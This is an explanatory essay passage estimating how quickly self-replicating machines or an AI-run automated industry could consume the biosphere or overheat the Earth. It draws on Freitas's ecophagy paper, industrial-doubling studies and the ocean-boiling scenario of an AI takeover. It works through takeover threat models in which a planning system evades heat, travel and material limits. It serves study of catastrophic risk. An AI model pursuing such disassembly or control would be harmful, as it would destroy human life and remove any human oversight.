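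The scientists who issued the warning therefore asked for restraint before the evidence was complete. *Scientists urge halt to research on creating synthetic "mirror" bacteria* (Field, 2024) describes their request as a call to stop the research, and the JCVI announcement adds a call for wide discussion among scientists and policymakers. Several of the scientists also helped to plan meetings in 2025 at the Institut Pasteur in France, the University of Manchester and the National University of Singapore, where other researchers could scrutinise the findings.

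Mirror bacteria would be a strange choice for harvesting carbon, because they would be unusually bad at digesting the living matter around them. They could kill a great deal of it without breaking it down. But they are a strong counterexample to the idea that a dangerous new replicator would need exotic materials or better chemistry than life has. A mirror cell would use the same chemistry in mirror image, and its advantage would be that nothing else had evolved to deal with it.

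### What AI adds to the laboratory work

AI systems can now do some of the skilled work that atomic-scale experiments depend on. In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) had language models operate a scanning tunnelling microscope to restore its damaged tip. This normally takes an expert much trial and error, because nobody can see the end of the tip directly and the same treatment may sharpen or ruin it. After some training from a human operator, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished in 71 minutes without further help. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 took 116 minutes with a different tip and a jammed positioning motor, a fault described in the prompt.

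The models did worse when there was a fault they had not been told about. When the operator secretly bent a tip, the AI agent tried every procedure it had and detected that the readings made no sense, but never identified the cause. The human who took over could not get a proper image with the bent tip either. In another run, the agent spent 222 minutes looking for a clean patch of surface and failed. The operator then turned the sample holder by hand, and the agent finished in 29 minutes. Much of the difference was due to physical access, which better robots could provide.

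Alonso Perez and colleagues describe machine-learning systems that have learned to pull single molecules out of a layer and to move individual silver atoms. They also note that automated assembly predates these systems. More than a decade ago, a microscope was building atomically perfect structures without step-by-step human control, and an atomic memory made soon afterwards took many thousands of automated moves. AI mainly improves how each move is chosen and how the system responds when one goes wrong, which are the parts of a long assembly sequence that most need improvement.

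The tools and reactions also have to be designed, and calculations accurate enough to predict a reaction can require an enormous amount of computing as the system grows. For some methods, the work increases with the seventh power of the number of electrons, so doubling the system multiplies the work by 128. Methods that need less computing use approximations, and their errors can be larger than the energy differences that matter. Cowie and colleagues had this problem with their carbon tool. Their calculations on simplified molecules gave bond energies of 5.200 electronvolts for germanium–carbon and 5.139 for silicon–carbon, which suggests that the silicon bond should break slightly more easily. But in the experiments, the germanium bond broke in the great majority of attempts.

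AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, shows how AI can avoid a calculation that needs a great deal of computing. It learned from a public database that now holds hundreds of thousands of protein structures determined by experiment. Such data gives an AI designer a large head start in biology. No comparable record exists of which molecular tools work on which surfaces, so somebody would first have to run the experiments. Even in biology, a designer cannot tell from a protein's shape whether a cell with thousands of altered genes will live, and would still have to make the cell and grow it to find out.

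The two camps disagree mainly about whether a much more capable system could skip this stage. One participant in the online debate imagined 10,000 of the best human engineers with perfect memories, a billion years to think, a fixed amount of computing power and effectively no useful experiments. The participant gave them perhaps a 40 per cent chance of designing working nanotechnology. The head of a molecular nanotechnology company answered that they would have no chance, because they would need measurements that nobody has made and could not get them by thinking.

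The second position is more convincing for a design that has to work the first time, but a system able to run its own experiments would not have to get everything right at once. The published yields for placing carbon come from 351 attempts, and a thousand automated microscopes could make that many in a small fraction of the time. "Years of laboratory work" is a fair estimate for a few teams with a few instruments. An AI system with many laboratories would need less time, though steps that cannot run in parallel, such as waiting for cells to grow, would limit the speedup.

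### How much rests on experiment

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| A designed tool can add or remove chosen atoms | Hundreds of experiments on silicon, in a vacuum at 77 K or colder |
| A replicator can live in the open on sunlight or plant matter | Algae, fungi and bacteria |
| A mirror bacterium could live and multiply | The symmetry of chemistry and the example of ordinary bacteria; nobody has made one |
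| A diamondoid factory could make another factory | Designs and calculations, with no known law of physics against it |
| Designed organisms could build computers or power stations | The fact that human societies do so; no experiment with a designed organism |
| A diamondoid microbe could feed on leaves and copy itself | No experiment, and strong chemical objections |

"No known barrier" means different things in different rows. Ordinary bacteria already provide a working design for mirror bacteria, and the missing step is to make a reversed copy. Nobody has a complete design for the diamondoid microbe to test, so the lack of a proven barrier may only mean that nobody has developed the design far enough to find one.

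## How fast living matter could be converted

Suppose a person or a machine system built a free-living replicator that could digest any living thing. In his 2000 paper, Freitas estimated how quickly such replicators could convert the biosphere, considering one limit at a time. If copying time were the only limit, they would finish in about two hours. If they also had to keep the planet from warming by more than about 4 °C, the last doubling alone would take 20 months. The difference is due to waste heat, which he probably overestimated by a factor of several.

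### Copying time

Freitas describes unrestricted growth with the equation

M(t) = M₀ · e^(t/τ)

where M₀ is the mass of machines at the start, M(t) is their mass after a time t, and τ is the replication time. His smallest replicator has about 70 million atoms and weighs 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg. It builds with two arms that each make about a million placements a second, and he puts its replication time at 100 seconds. The machines run out of carbon when their mass reaches about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg, which is 7 × 10³² times the starting mass. The natural logarithm of that number is about 76, so the growth takes 76 × 100 = 7,600 seconds.

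This equation applies to machines whose parts start working as soon as they are built. If each machine must be complete before it can help, the total mass doubles every 100 seconds, and 109 doublings take about three hours.

The amount of living matter hardly affects how long conversion would take. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018) combined hundreds of studies in *The biomass distribution on Earth* and estimated that all life contains about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, half of what Freitas had assumed. Halving the carbon would let the machines finish about 70 seconds sooner. The estimate could be off by a factor of 1.7 in either direction, which would change the time by less than a minute.

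The replication time matters much more, because the total is proportional to it. At 1,000 seconds per copy, Drexler's figure for a general manufacturing system, the conversion would take 21 hours. Freitas also considered one second per copy but thought it probably unachievable. The arms would have to move a hundred times faster, which would make the machine much hotter and its parts vibrate more. In one of Drexler's examples, a tiny force sensor gives a false reading 0.2 per cent of the time at 300 K (27 °C) and 16 per cent at 1,000 K.

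Crowding would slow the machines well before they ran out of material. Michael Lorrey (2000), in a mailing-list discussion of the paper, pointed out that only the machines at the edge of a colony can reach new material. Those in the middle have to shut down, consume their neighbours or wait for material to be brought to them. If the edge advances at a steady speed, the colony's area grows with the square of time, which is far slower than exponential growth.

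### Travel

Replicators also have to reach their food. Freitas gives the shortest time in which they could spread over the whole planet as

t = √(4πR²/N) / v

where R is the Earth's radius, N is the number of evenly spaced places where they start, and v is their speed. He takes v to be 10 metres a second, about the average speed of the wind. From a single starting point, the machines need about a month. From 10,000 points they need six hours, and from 100 million points, roughly two kilometres apart, they need a few minutes.

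A laboratory accident would normally begin in one place, so the one-month figure applies to it. Conversion could easily take longer, since the wind does not blow in all directions at once and the machines would have to cross oceans that contain little living matter to convert. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that about 1 per cent of living matter is in the sea, which is fifty times Freitas's figure but still very little. Spreading seed machines over the globe beforehand would require aircraft and planning.

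### Scarce elements

Living matter has plenty of carbon for diamondoid machines but little of some other elements in the classic designs. Freitas compared the composition of three such designs with that of the Earth's crust and that of the human body, which he used to represent living matter. A machine that needs an element at forty times its concentration in the raw material has to process forty times as much material, so he assumed that copying would slow in proportion.

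| Element | Share of the machine by weight | Best natural source | Copying takes longer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur | 3.7–8.0% | Living matter, 0.20% | 19–41 |
| Fluorine | 0–0.8% | Crust, 0.03% | Up to 26 |
| Nitrogen | 3.6–25% | Living matter, 1.3% | 3–19 |
| Phosphorus | 0–9.4% | Living matter, 0.7% | Up to 13 |
| Carbon | 20–58% | Living matter, 23% | Up to 3 |

At worst, the shortage of sulphur would stretch the replication time from 100 to 4,100 seconds and the whole conversion from two hours to three and a half days. It would also limit the final mass of machines, unless they collected more sulphur from soil or rock. By these figures, all living matter contains about 10¹³ kg of sulphur, enough for about 2.7 × 10¹⁴ kg of the design that needs the least sulphur. That is about a quarter of the mass that the carbon would allow.

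Similar shortages are common in nature, and plankton in much of the open ocean could grow faster if the water contained more iron. But an engineer can choose which elements a replicator is made of. Freitas expected careful design to remove most of the difficulty with phosphorus, nitrogen and fluorine, and there is no obvious reason why sulphur should be different.

### Regrowth

Freitas estimates that the machines would have to remove 0.4 to 10 per cent of living matter a year to outpace plant regrowth. The lower figure comes from the carbon that land and sea were absorbing each year, about 5 × 10¹² kg, and the upper figure is roughly the total annual production of the world's plants and plankton.

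The newer census halves the stock of living matter without changing the yearly growth, so both percentages roughly double. The upper one is then a little misleading, because much of the growth comes from a very small stock of marine plankton that replaces itself quickly. According to the Encyclopedia of the Environment's *Distribution of biomass on the planet*, annual production is about 56 billion tonnes of carbon on land and 49 billion tonnes at sea. On land, yearly growth is about 12 per cent of the plants' mass. Anything that could clear the land within a few years would therefore outpace regrowth, which would itself decline as fewer plants remained.

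### The heat limit

Machines that break matter down and rebuild it give off heat, and in the long run the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. The amount it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. Freitas chose a maximum temperature, worked out how much power the planet would radiate at that temperature, and subtracted the power arriving as sunlight. The machines could give off the remainder without making the planet any hotter. The shortest time for the last doubling is therefore

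t = E / (2.8 × 10⁷ · T⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷)

E is the heat in joules that the machines give off during that doubling, T is the highest permitted temperature in kelvins, and t is in seconds. The first term in the brackets is the power the planet radiates and the second is the sunlight, both in watts. The last doubling matters most because it produces as much machinery as all the earlier ones together.

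With no machines, the two terms cancel at 281 K, or 8 °C. The real Earth is about 7 °C warmer, mostly because of the greenhouse effect, which the formula leaves out. For 4 °C of warming, the calculation goes as follows:

- At 285 K, the planet radiates 2.8 × 10⁷ × 285⁴ = 1.847 × 10¹⁷ watts.
- Subtracting sunlight leaves 9.7 × 10¹⁵ watts for the machines.
- At 100 million joules per kilogram, converting 5 × 10¹⁵ kg gives off 5 × 10²³ joules.
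- Dividing the heat by the power gives 5.1 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months.

The machines' heat allowance is about 19 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. That is several hundred times humanity's present waste heat, which Balbi and Lingam (2024) put at about 0.04 watts per square metre in *Waste Heat and Habitability*.

The result depends heavily on the permitted temperature and on how wasteful the machines are. These times for the last doubling come from the same formula:

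| Highest temperature | 100 MJ/kg | 10 MJ/kg | 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 K (12 °C) | 20 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 300 K (27 °C) | 16 weeks | 11 days | 2.7 hours |
| 373 K (100 °C) | 16 days | 38 hours | 23 minutes |

Freitas extended his table to 5,000 K, but the hottest rows barely apply to consuming living things. Water boils at 373 K, sugar starts to decompose at 433 K, and wood can catch fire at about 500 K.

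He wrote in his abstract that the whole conversion would take about 20 months at 4 °C of warming, but the body of the paper implies about twice that. The machines multiply exponentially until they reach their heat allowance. After that, they can build only a fixed number of kilograms per second, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. If the last doubling takes time t, the earlier ones take t/2, t/4 and so on, for a total of about 2t.

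He works through an example at 300 K with a replication time of 100 seconds. The machines reach the limit when they weigh 5 × 10¹⁰ kg, 0.001 per cent of living matter. Exponential growth from a single machine would reach that mass in under two hours, and the remaining 17 doublings would take about seven months.

### Which kilograms give off the heat?

Drexler's 100 million joules is the heat given off per kilogram of finished product. Freitas multiplied it by the mass of all living matter, 5 × 10¹⁵ kg, including the water and other material that would end up as sludge. By his own account, no more than 23 per cent of living matter could become machinery, and the last doubling would build only half of that. Counting only the machinery built in the last doubling divides the time by almost nine.

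| What gives off 100 MJ/kg in the last doubling | Heat (joules) | Time at 4 °C of warming |
|---|---|---|
| All living matter, as in the original calculation | 5 × 10²³ | 20 months |
| Half of living matter | 2.5 × 10²³ | 10 months |
| The machinery built in that doubling | 5.8 × 10²² | 10 weeks |
| The same, with the newer carbon estimate | 2.8 × 10²² | 5 weeks |

The energy supply is a second reason to doubt the original value. Freitas calculated that burning the entire biosphere would release about 10²³ joules, a fifth of the heat he assumed for the last doubling. Machines that got their energy from plants and animals could not release that much heat. If they released half of the biosphere's energy in the last doubling, the formula gives about two months, close to the ten weeks in the table.

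A better climate calculation lengthens the times somewhat. Freitas assumed that the Earth absorbs all the sunlight that reaches it, but it reflects about 30 per cent. Balbi and Lingam allow for this and for the greenhouse effect. They give the warming ΔT of a planet that starts at temperature T₀ as

ΔT/T₀ = (1 + 4Q / ((1 − A)S))^¼ − 1

where Q is the waste heat per square metre, S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (about 1,361 watts per square metre), and A is the share reflected. Starting from 288 K, 4 °C of warming corresponds to 13.5 watts per square metre instead of 19. The original 20 months then becomes 28, and the five weeks in the last row becomes about six and a half. Their formula is still very simple. It gave 0.36 °C of warming in a case where detailed climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54, so the real allowance may be smaller and the times a little longer again.

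With both corrections, machines that gave off 100 million joules per kilogram of product would need about six and a half weeks for the last doubling and three months for the whole heat-limited phase. These times are still far longer than two hours, so heat would still limit the rate of conversion, but they are much shorter than the published figure.

### Must the machines be so wasteful?

The figure of 100 million joules is Drexler's assumption for methods not specially designed to save energy. He thought that 0.1 million might be possible if nearly every step were reversible, but no known design comes close to that. Freitas calculated that the living world uses about 38 million joules to fix a kilogram of carbon, and he did not expect early nanotechnology to be much more efficient.

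A fast-growing bacterium does considerably better. The figures in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (England, 2012) work out to about 5 million joules of heat per kilogram of dry *E. coli*, with one division every 20 minutes. The comparison favors the bacterium, because it was growing in a rich broth that already contained many of the parts it needed. A machine that built diamond out of leaves would have to do much more chemistry.

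England calculated the minimum heat for such a cell from a general formula, which depends on how fast a replicator grows and how slowly it falls apart. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that no such general minimum exists, in which case the formula does not rule out replicators that are fast, durable and very efficient. The derivation compares copying with its exact reverse, in which a bacterium turns back into the food it came from. Real bacteria die in other ways, at a rate that has no fixed relation to the heat of copying. When Kolchinsky puts their actual death rate into the formula, the minimum is less than the energy a cell gets from one molecule of ATP, its ordinary fuel. A real bacterium gives off about 50 billion times that minimum.

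This removes one argument for a high minimum, but it does not show that anyone could build an efficient replicator. Each chemical step must still release some energy to run forward reliably at a useful speed.

### Finney and Bradbury

In May 2000, soon after the paper appeared, the programmer Hal Finney criticized its 20-month figure in *Freitas on Gray Goo*. He praised the numbers but objected to the scenario behind them. He argued that the machines would take 20 months only if they were trying to take over the biosphere unnoticed, which he called absurd because people would notice the loss of New York regardless of the global temperature.

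Finney also thought the machines were implausibly wasteful. Drexler's estimate was for systems in which saving energy is not a main aim, but a replicator that had to hide its heat would need to save energy. Even plants use less than 100 million joules per kilogram. Finney calculated that at 10 million, the seven-month case would shrink to about three weeks.

Robert Bradbury (2000), who had reviewed drafts of the paper, agreed that people would notice sooner, but said the paper was meant to set general limits because modeling how the machines would advance through different environments would have been much more complicated. He argued that a machine can save energy only by working slowly. Cells move most of their molecules by diffusion, which is slow but produces little heat. To work faster than cells, a replicator would need faster transport, which would produce more heat. He also expected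 early nanotechnology to be less efficient than biology, which has had billions of years to improve.

Bradbury is right that speed usually takes extra energy and that nobody had a concrete design for an efficient replicator. But he also wrote that he knew of no evidence that something could be both efficient and fast, and *E. coli* in broth is at least a partial counterexample. It gives off about a twentieth of the heat that Freitas assumed and divides almost as fast as any living thing. Finney's argument about the number is stronger, because a limit on all possible replicators should not depend on how inefficient ones perform.

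In a second message, Finney asked what would happen if the machines did not slow down as the planet warmed. He estimated that it would take six or seven more doublings to go from 4 °C of warming to the boiling point of water. Without his rounding, the formula gives just over five doublings, which would take about nine minutes at 100 seconds each.

This arithmetic is correct for the machines' power, but the air would take much longer to warm up. Freitas gives the heat capacity of the atmosphere as 5 × 10²¹ joules per degree, so warming all of it by 88 degrees would take more than 4 × 10²³ joules. Supplying that much energy would take about two weeks, even at the power that would eventually keep the planet boiling. That is also more than four times the energy in all living matter, so machines that had only living matter for fuel would run out long before they boiled the planet.

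The replicators could still overheat their surroundings. Air conducts heat badly, and a thin layer of still air clings to leaves and soil. Freitas calculated that if the machines consumed everything in about three hours, a layer one centimetre thick would have to be about 7,000 degrees hotter on one side than on the other to carry the heat away. Over six months, the difference would be about 4 degrees. In reality, hot air would start to rise long before it reached thousands of degrees, as it does over a forest fire, but replicators that consumed a forest quickly would probably still struggle to keep it below boiling point.

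### Starting in the sea, in the air or on rock

Freitas's hypothetical sea-floor replicators would get only 0.5 million joules per kilogram of carbon by combining methane with carbon dioxide, so they might have to bring oxygen down from the surface. In the air, replicators with a radius of 1,000 nanometres would need more than three hours to collect enough carbon for a copy. Smaller ones would need less time but more protection from ultraviolet light. The smallest that could keep multiplying, with a radius of 275 nanometres, would copy itself in about 46 minutes, and its descendants could block out the sunlight in two days. They would then shade one another and stop growing exponentially, so they would need another 72 days to use up the rest of the carbon in the air. On bare rock, replicators made of elements such as silicon and aluminium would depend on sunlight for energy. Even if they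 were ideally distributed from the start, they would need about 2.6 years to match the mass of living things, by which time they would have converted the top centimetre of all the land.

The estimate for airborne replicators depends partly on how fragile they are. Freitas assumed that a machine fails as soon as ultraviolet light breaks a single chemical bond in it. Yudkowsky (2000) pointed out that this assumption is cautious for showing that a machine could work, but could understate how fast it could multiply. A machine that tolerated a thousand broken bonds could use a thinner shield, so it could be smaller and copy itself faster.

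### What a planner could change

Some of these limits apply to both grey goo and deliberate disassembly. Neither could build more carbon machinery than the available carbon allows, or get more energy from a tree than the tree contains. The same amount of heat would also take equally long to escape into space in both cases, if the planet had to stay below the same temperature.

The limits on travel and materials would constrain a planner much less. It could start at many sites, carry sulphur to where the machines needed it, and move food to the middle of a crowded colony. It could also use different machines in different places. Bradbury doubted that a replicator made mostly of carbon could grow in a desert or the Arctic, and thought that one that could build with several kinds of material would have to be designed.

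A planner could also convert less at first. Peter McCluskey (2000) suggested that a replicator could cut up living things and store most of the pieces for later. If it turned only a tenth of what it took into copies, it might spread about ten times as fast for the same heat, while still killing everything in its path. He concluded that the limit should be based on the least energy needed to disable living things rather than to convert them. This matters most if the system's goal is to take the land. A system that needed the material would still have to process the stored nine tenths eventually, although nothing alive would be left to interfere.

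Heat is easier to manage if some of it can be released away from where the machines are working. McCluskey also proposed moving it from the edge of the colony to ground that the machines had already stripped. The oceans could absorb far more. By Freitas's figures, even the 5 × 10²³ joules in his original calculation would warm them by less than a tenth of a degree. He objected that the machines would be touching leaves, not seawater, which is a serious difficulty for microbes scattered through a forest but less serious for a system that can build pipes or carry the wood to the coast.

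Running on sunlight would also reduce the added heat, because most of that energy would have warmed the Earth anyway. Balbi and Lingam show that solar panels add heat mainly by reflecting less light than the ground they cover. If panels reflect 10 per cent of sunlight and the ground reflects 30 per cent, the extra heat is about 22 per cent of the sunlight the panels absorb. By the figures in the rock scenario, solar-powered machines could then turn the carbon in all living things into machinery in about 15 weeks, using 100 million joules per kilogram. But they could reach that speed only once collectors covered all the land, and by then most of the forests would be gone.

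Temperature could also stop the smallest machines from copying themselves. In *A Proposal to Evaluate the Possibility of "Thermal Censorship"*, Freitas reports calculations suggesting that reactions for building diamond work very reliably at about 80 K but may go wrong at room temperature. A misplaced atom can ruin a part, and a microscopic replicator has no room for spare production lines or for checking every step. The paper is a funding proposal, so this is still a hypothesis. If it is right, a free-living diamondoid microbe might never finish a copy, while a nanofactory could refrigerate the small space where the reactions happen.

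Only a planner could keep to the 4 °C ceiling. Each machine in an uncontrolled swarm copies itself whenever it has food and energy, and cannot detect how much heat the others are producing on another continent. The swarm would therefore speed up until it ran short of a resource or its heat destroyed its food. For millions of tonnes of machines to slow down together and hold the planet at 12 °C for months, something would have to measure the temperature and signal them to stop.

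## Disassembly by ordinary-sized factories and robots

Deliberate disassembly does not require small machines. Harvesters, bulldozers and furnaces can take a forest apart, and they don't have to digest leaves at room temperature or fit a vacuum chamber inside a cell-sized shell. An excavator cannot build another excavator, but it is part of a network of mines, refineries, power stations, chip plants and vehicle factories that can build all of its own machines. If robots did all the work that people now do in that network, the network as a whole would be a replicator.

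An industry of ordinary-sized factories and robots would have to grow a good deal before it could consume the biosphere. Freitas and Zachary (1981) estimated that human civilisation's total industrial output was roughly four billion tonnes a year. Freitas later estimated that living things weigh about five trillion tonnes, so an industry that processed them at that rate would need 1,250 years. After doubling in size ten times, it would need about fifteen months.

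### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study team at the University of Santa Clara designed a factory that would copy itself on the Moon. The team's report in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) proposes landing a 100-tonne "seed" that would grow by processing local materials with established methods.

In Freitas and Zachary's design, paving robots melt lunar soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs. Mining robots dig up the surrounding ground and carry it to a chemical plant, which extracts the useful elements. A fabrication section turns these into parts, an assembly section turns the parts into machines, and solar cells form a roof over everything. The unpacked seed would be 120 metres across and make 100 tonnes of its own components a year.

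Freitas and Zachary estimate that the factory could be producing about a million tonnes a year after ten years and four billion after eighteen. These figures depend on how the machines share the work. If each factory builds only its own copy, output doubles once a year after a year of setting up, and reaches only 51,200 tonnes in the tenth year. Freitas and Zachary instead assume that all the finished machinery works together on the next copy, so each new machine helps as soon as it is built. Output then doubles about every eight months, and after eighteen years it is nearly 300 times greater than if each factory built only its own copy.

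Freitas and Zachary assumed the one-year copying time as a trial value, and they describe their component figures as "only crude estimates". Judging by their power figure of 1.7 megawatts, the factory would also be wasteful. It would use roughly 540 million joules for each kilogram it made, about five times the heat that Drexler assumed for molecular manufacturing.

### Closure

Closure is the share of a system's parts that it can make itself. Engineers apply the same idea to materials, energy and instructions. A fully closed factory still takes in ore and sunlight, but it needs nothing manufactured elsewhere. Freitas and Merkle explain that it must be able to make every kind of part, in sufficient numbers and fast enough.

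Designers work towards closure by adding machines to make the parts a factory lacks, but those machines may contain other parts it cannot make. Suppose a factory lacks 1,000 kinds of part, and the machines that would make them contain another 500 kinds it lacks. The total comes to about 2,000 if the number keeps halving with each round of additions. But if each missing part adds at least one new one on average, the list never ends and the factory cannot reach closure.

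Studies of manufacturing in space concluded that 90 to 96 per cent closure was attainable, although they did not cover factories that copy themselves. Engineers call the parts that must still be imported "vitamin parts", after the nutrients the body needs but cannot make. At 96 per cent closure, NASA's seed would need only four tonnes of imports per copy, but an industry making four billion tonnes a year would need 160 million tonnes. Microchips are usually listed first among vitamin parts, because making a few ounces of them takes many tonnes of equipment.

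Working hardware is much further from closure than these percentages suggest. *Are self replicating machines feasible* starts from a 72 kg package designed to extract water and oxygen from lunar soil, a small part of what NASA's seed would have to do.

On Earth, an entire economy already has closure. Freitas and Merkle quote the remark that the factories of the United States must be able to make more factories, "or where else did they come from?" They also cite Ford's River Rouge complex outside Detroit, which took in ore, coal, lumber and rubber and produced finished cars. River Rouge is a weaker example, since a plant can make every part of a car without being able to make its own blast furnaces.

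People run the economy, but Freitas and Merkle count a system as self-replicating if it builds all of its own structure, whoever controls it. That definition is reasonable, but a machine system operating without people would also have to replace their labour. Taking over existing industry would still work better than starting with a separate seed factory, because existing industry already makes the chips.

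### How fast industry could double

The most careful estimate comes from *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026). Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, assumes that AI can do all the cognitive work that people do and can therefore operate robots. He uses 2017 US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what buildings and equipment each one holds. An aluminium smelter, for example, needs certain amounts of electricity, ore and machining. Binder then uses a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together while supplying one another's needs.

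He estimates that an economy that could manufacture its own workers would double about every year, or in somewhat under two years once he includes construction time. Today's economy grows far more slowly because it has nobody to staff extra factories, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest replacing worn-out equipment. With manufactured workers, an economy could reinvest nearly everything. If it reinvested only half, it would still double every 20 months.

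Binder's calculation is cautious in one respect, because it assumes no new technology. But it leaves out the increasing effort needed to mine poorer ores, though mining is only about 1 per cent of output. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and an economy without fossil fuels would double closer to every two years. The annual rate applies only once the automated sector has taken shape. Binder expects total production to take several years to double from today's level, using today's factories as the starting point. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

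*The industrial explosion* (2025), a note from the research group Forethought, likewise estimates that automated factories could copy themselves about once a year with present physical technology, and Forethought's researchers expect growth to speed up from there. Davidson and MacAskill describe three phases in a later podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*: AI systems direct human workers, then autonomous machinery replicates, and finally manufacturing becomes atomically precise. They also discuss a case for doubling times of a week. On this account, a system could start without molecular manufacturing, because ordinary industry could grow large enough to develop it.

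Shorter estimates have weaker support. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a worker paid $30 an hour could pay for itself in six weeks, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses similar reasoning to suggest that the robot population could double in months. But a robot's earnings can buy a second robot only if a factory can build it, and those earnings would fall as robots became plentiful.

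The same paper suggests that industry could eventually double as fast as fruit flies do, if society could build useful robots that replicate at that rate. Engineered systems might even double faster than flies, because a planner can accept a large short-term loss to build infrastructure that brings later gains, which evolution cannot do. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* accepts fruit flies as proof that physical things can double very quickly, but calls the comparison weak evidence about what AI could build. The criticism is fair, because flies grow by eating complex molecules that other organisms have already made, and they don't have to build infrastructure such as power stations.

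| Estimate | Doubling time | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Freitas and Zachary | One year, or about eight months with shared work | A trial value for a 100-tonne lunar factory |
| Binder | About one year, or under two with construction time | Purchases and equipment of US industries in 2017 |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | Months, for robots alone | How quickly a robot could earn the price of another |
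| Davidson and MacAskill | Possibly a week | Technology that nobody has built |

The evidence therefore best supports a doubling time of one or two years, provided that machines can do the work. Doubling in a week would require a different kind of factory, because no existing factory can build another nearly that fast.

### What robots could do in 2026

Robots have helped make robots for decades. Freitas and Zachary report that in 1980 the Japanese company Fujitsu FANUC planned a factory in which industrial robots would build other robots under 100 human supervisors. This did not start an industrial explosion, because people still mined the ore, made the components and put up the buildings. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) reports that the world produced about 570,000 robotic arms in 2025 and that output had doubled only once in eight years.

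Production of humanoid robots is growing much faster, from a tiny base. Manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025, and output had been doubling every six months. Denain and Rivière warn against drawing strong conclusions from this growth, because most of the robots could do little useful work and buyers mainly wanted them for research or marketing. The American company Agility was making an estimated 150 to 500 humanoids a year in a factory with a stated target of 10,000.

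The software that controls robots was improving. In August 2026, Binder reported that robots could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers, and that language models could operate robot arms and fly drones. These skills are a small part of what a mine or a chip plant requires, and Binder judged that AI systems at the time were not close to doing all human work.

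Denain and Rivière also estimated how quickly production could grow if robots suddenly became much more capable. The tightest limit is the supply of precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Existing output could supply about 500,000 humanoids a year if no other industry used these reducers. New factories take six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

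That forecast assumes human managers and workers, and mostly leaves out robots building robots. The omission may matter less than expected in final assembly. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories for 10 million humanoids a year would need about 40,000 people to build them and at most 120,000 to run them. If the robots could do those jobs, six days' output would supply that workforce. Robots would save more time by making gearboxes and constructing factories than by doing final assembly.

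### Fourteen doublings to boiling point

An industry that kept doubling would eventually overheat the Earth, because nearly all the energy it used would end up as heat. DSHR's Blog (2026) discusses this ceiling, which Nachtrieb and Smith named the "Kelvin Limit" in a list of limits on AI data centre growth. It applies mainly to fusion and fossil fuels, which add new heat to the planet.

The Earth's surface would radiate about 5.4 × 10¹⁷ watts at 373 K, the boiling point of water, according to the heat equation that Freitas used. Sunlight supplies 1.75 × 10¹⁷ of that, so industry would have to supply the other 3.7 × 10¹⁷. People currently use about 2 × 10¹³ watts, so power use would have to grow by a factor of about 18,000, or slightly more than 14 doublings. This growth would take five centuries at 2 per cent a year, or 14 years at one doubling a year.

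Balbi and Lingam's formula, which also allows for the greenhouse effect and reflected sunlight, lowers the answer to about 13.4 doublings. It also gives the warming along the way:

| Doublings from today's energy use | Industrial heat (watts) | Warming from that heat |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 0.4 °C |
| 8 | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 3 °C |
| 10 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 11 °C |
| 12 | 8 × 10¹⁶ | 40 °C |
| 13.4 | 2.2 × 10¹⁷ | 85 °C |

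The real warming would probably be greater, because warm air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas. Carbon dioxide from the same industry would add more. But these corrections hardly change the number of doublings, since halving the required heat removes only one. Most of the biosphere would be in serious danger by the tenth doubling.

Sunlight on Earth amounts to less than half of the required 3.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, so the energy would have to come from another source. Burning all the coal in Freitas's inventory would supply the required power for ten days to three weeks. Nuclear fusion could supply it if someone made fusion work on a vast scale, since the heavy hydrogen in seawater holds enough energy to boil the oceans thousands of times over.

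Heating the oceans would also take time. Bringing them to boiling point requires about 5 × 10²⁶ joules, more than forty years' output at 3.7 × 10¹⁷ watts even if no heat escaped. An industry that kept doubling every year would reach that point in about five more years, and could boil the oceans away roughly three years after that.

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* ends with a scenario of this kind. In The Spectator's summary, tiny fusion generators copy themselves every hour, and the oceans boil as the planet reaches temperatures only machines can stand. If the first generator produced one kilowatt, hourly doubling would bring total output past 3.7 × 10¹⁷ watts in about two days.

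In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, a page of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares call the individual technologies speculative. They are more confident that a superintelligence would push its technology close to the limits of physics, and they list "boiling the oceans as coolant" among their guesses about what it would do. Water absorbs a great deal of heat as it warms and evaporates, so an industry cooled by the oceans could for a while produce heat faster than the planet can radiate it. If the industry ran at ten times 3.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, the oceans could absorb the excess for about thirty years.

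They refer readers to Freitas's paper on ecophagy, which supports the general point about waste heat but describes a much smaller process. Boiling away the oceans would take about 7,000 times as much heat as Freitas assumed for the last doubling of machines that consumed all living matter. The boiling would be a by-product of a fusion-powered industry, and surface life would have died long before the oceans were gone.

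A system also probably wouldn't gain much by staying on Earth for so long. Heat makes power stations less efficient and electronics less reliable, and the system could build in space instead. One participant in an online discussion guessed that boiling the oceans would save it only several days, which would matter mainly to a system in a race.

### Taking Mercury apart

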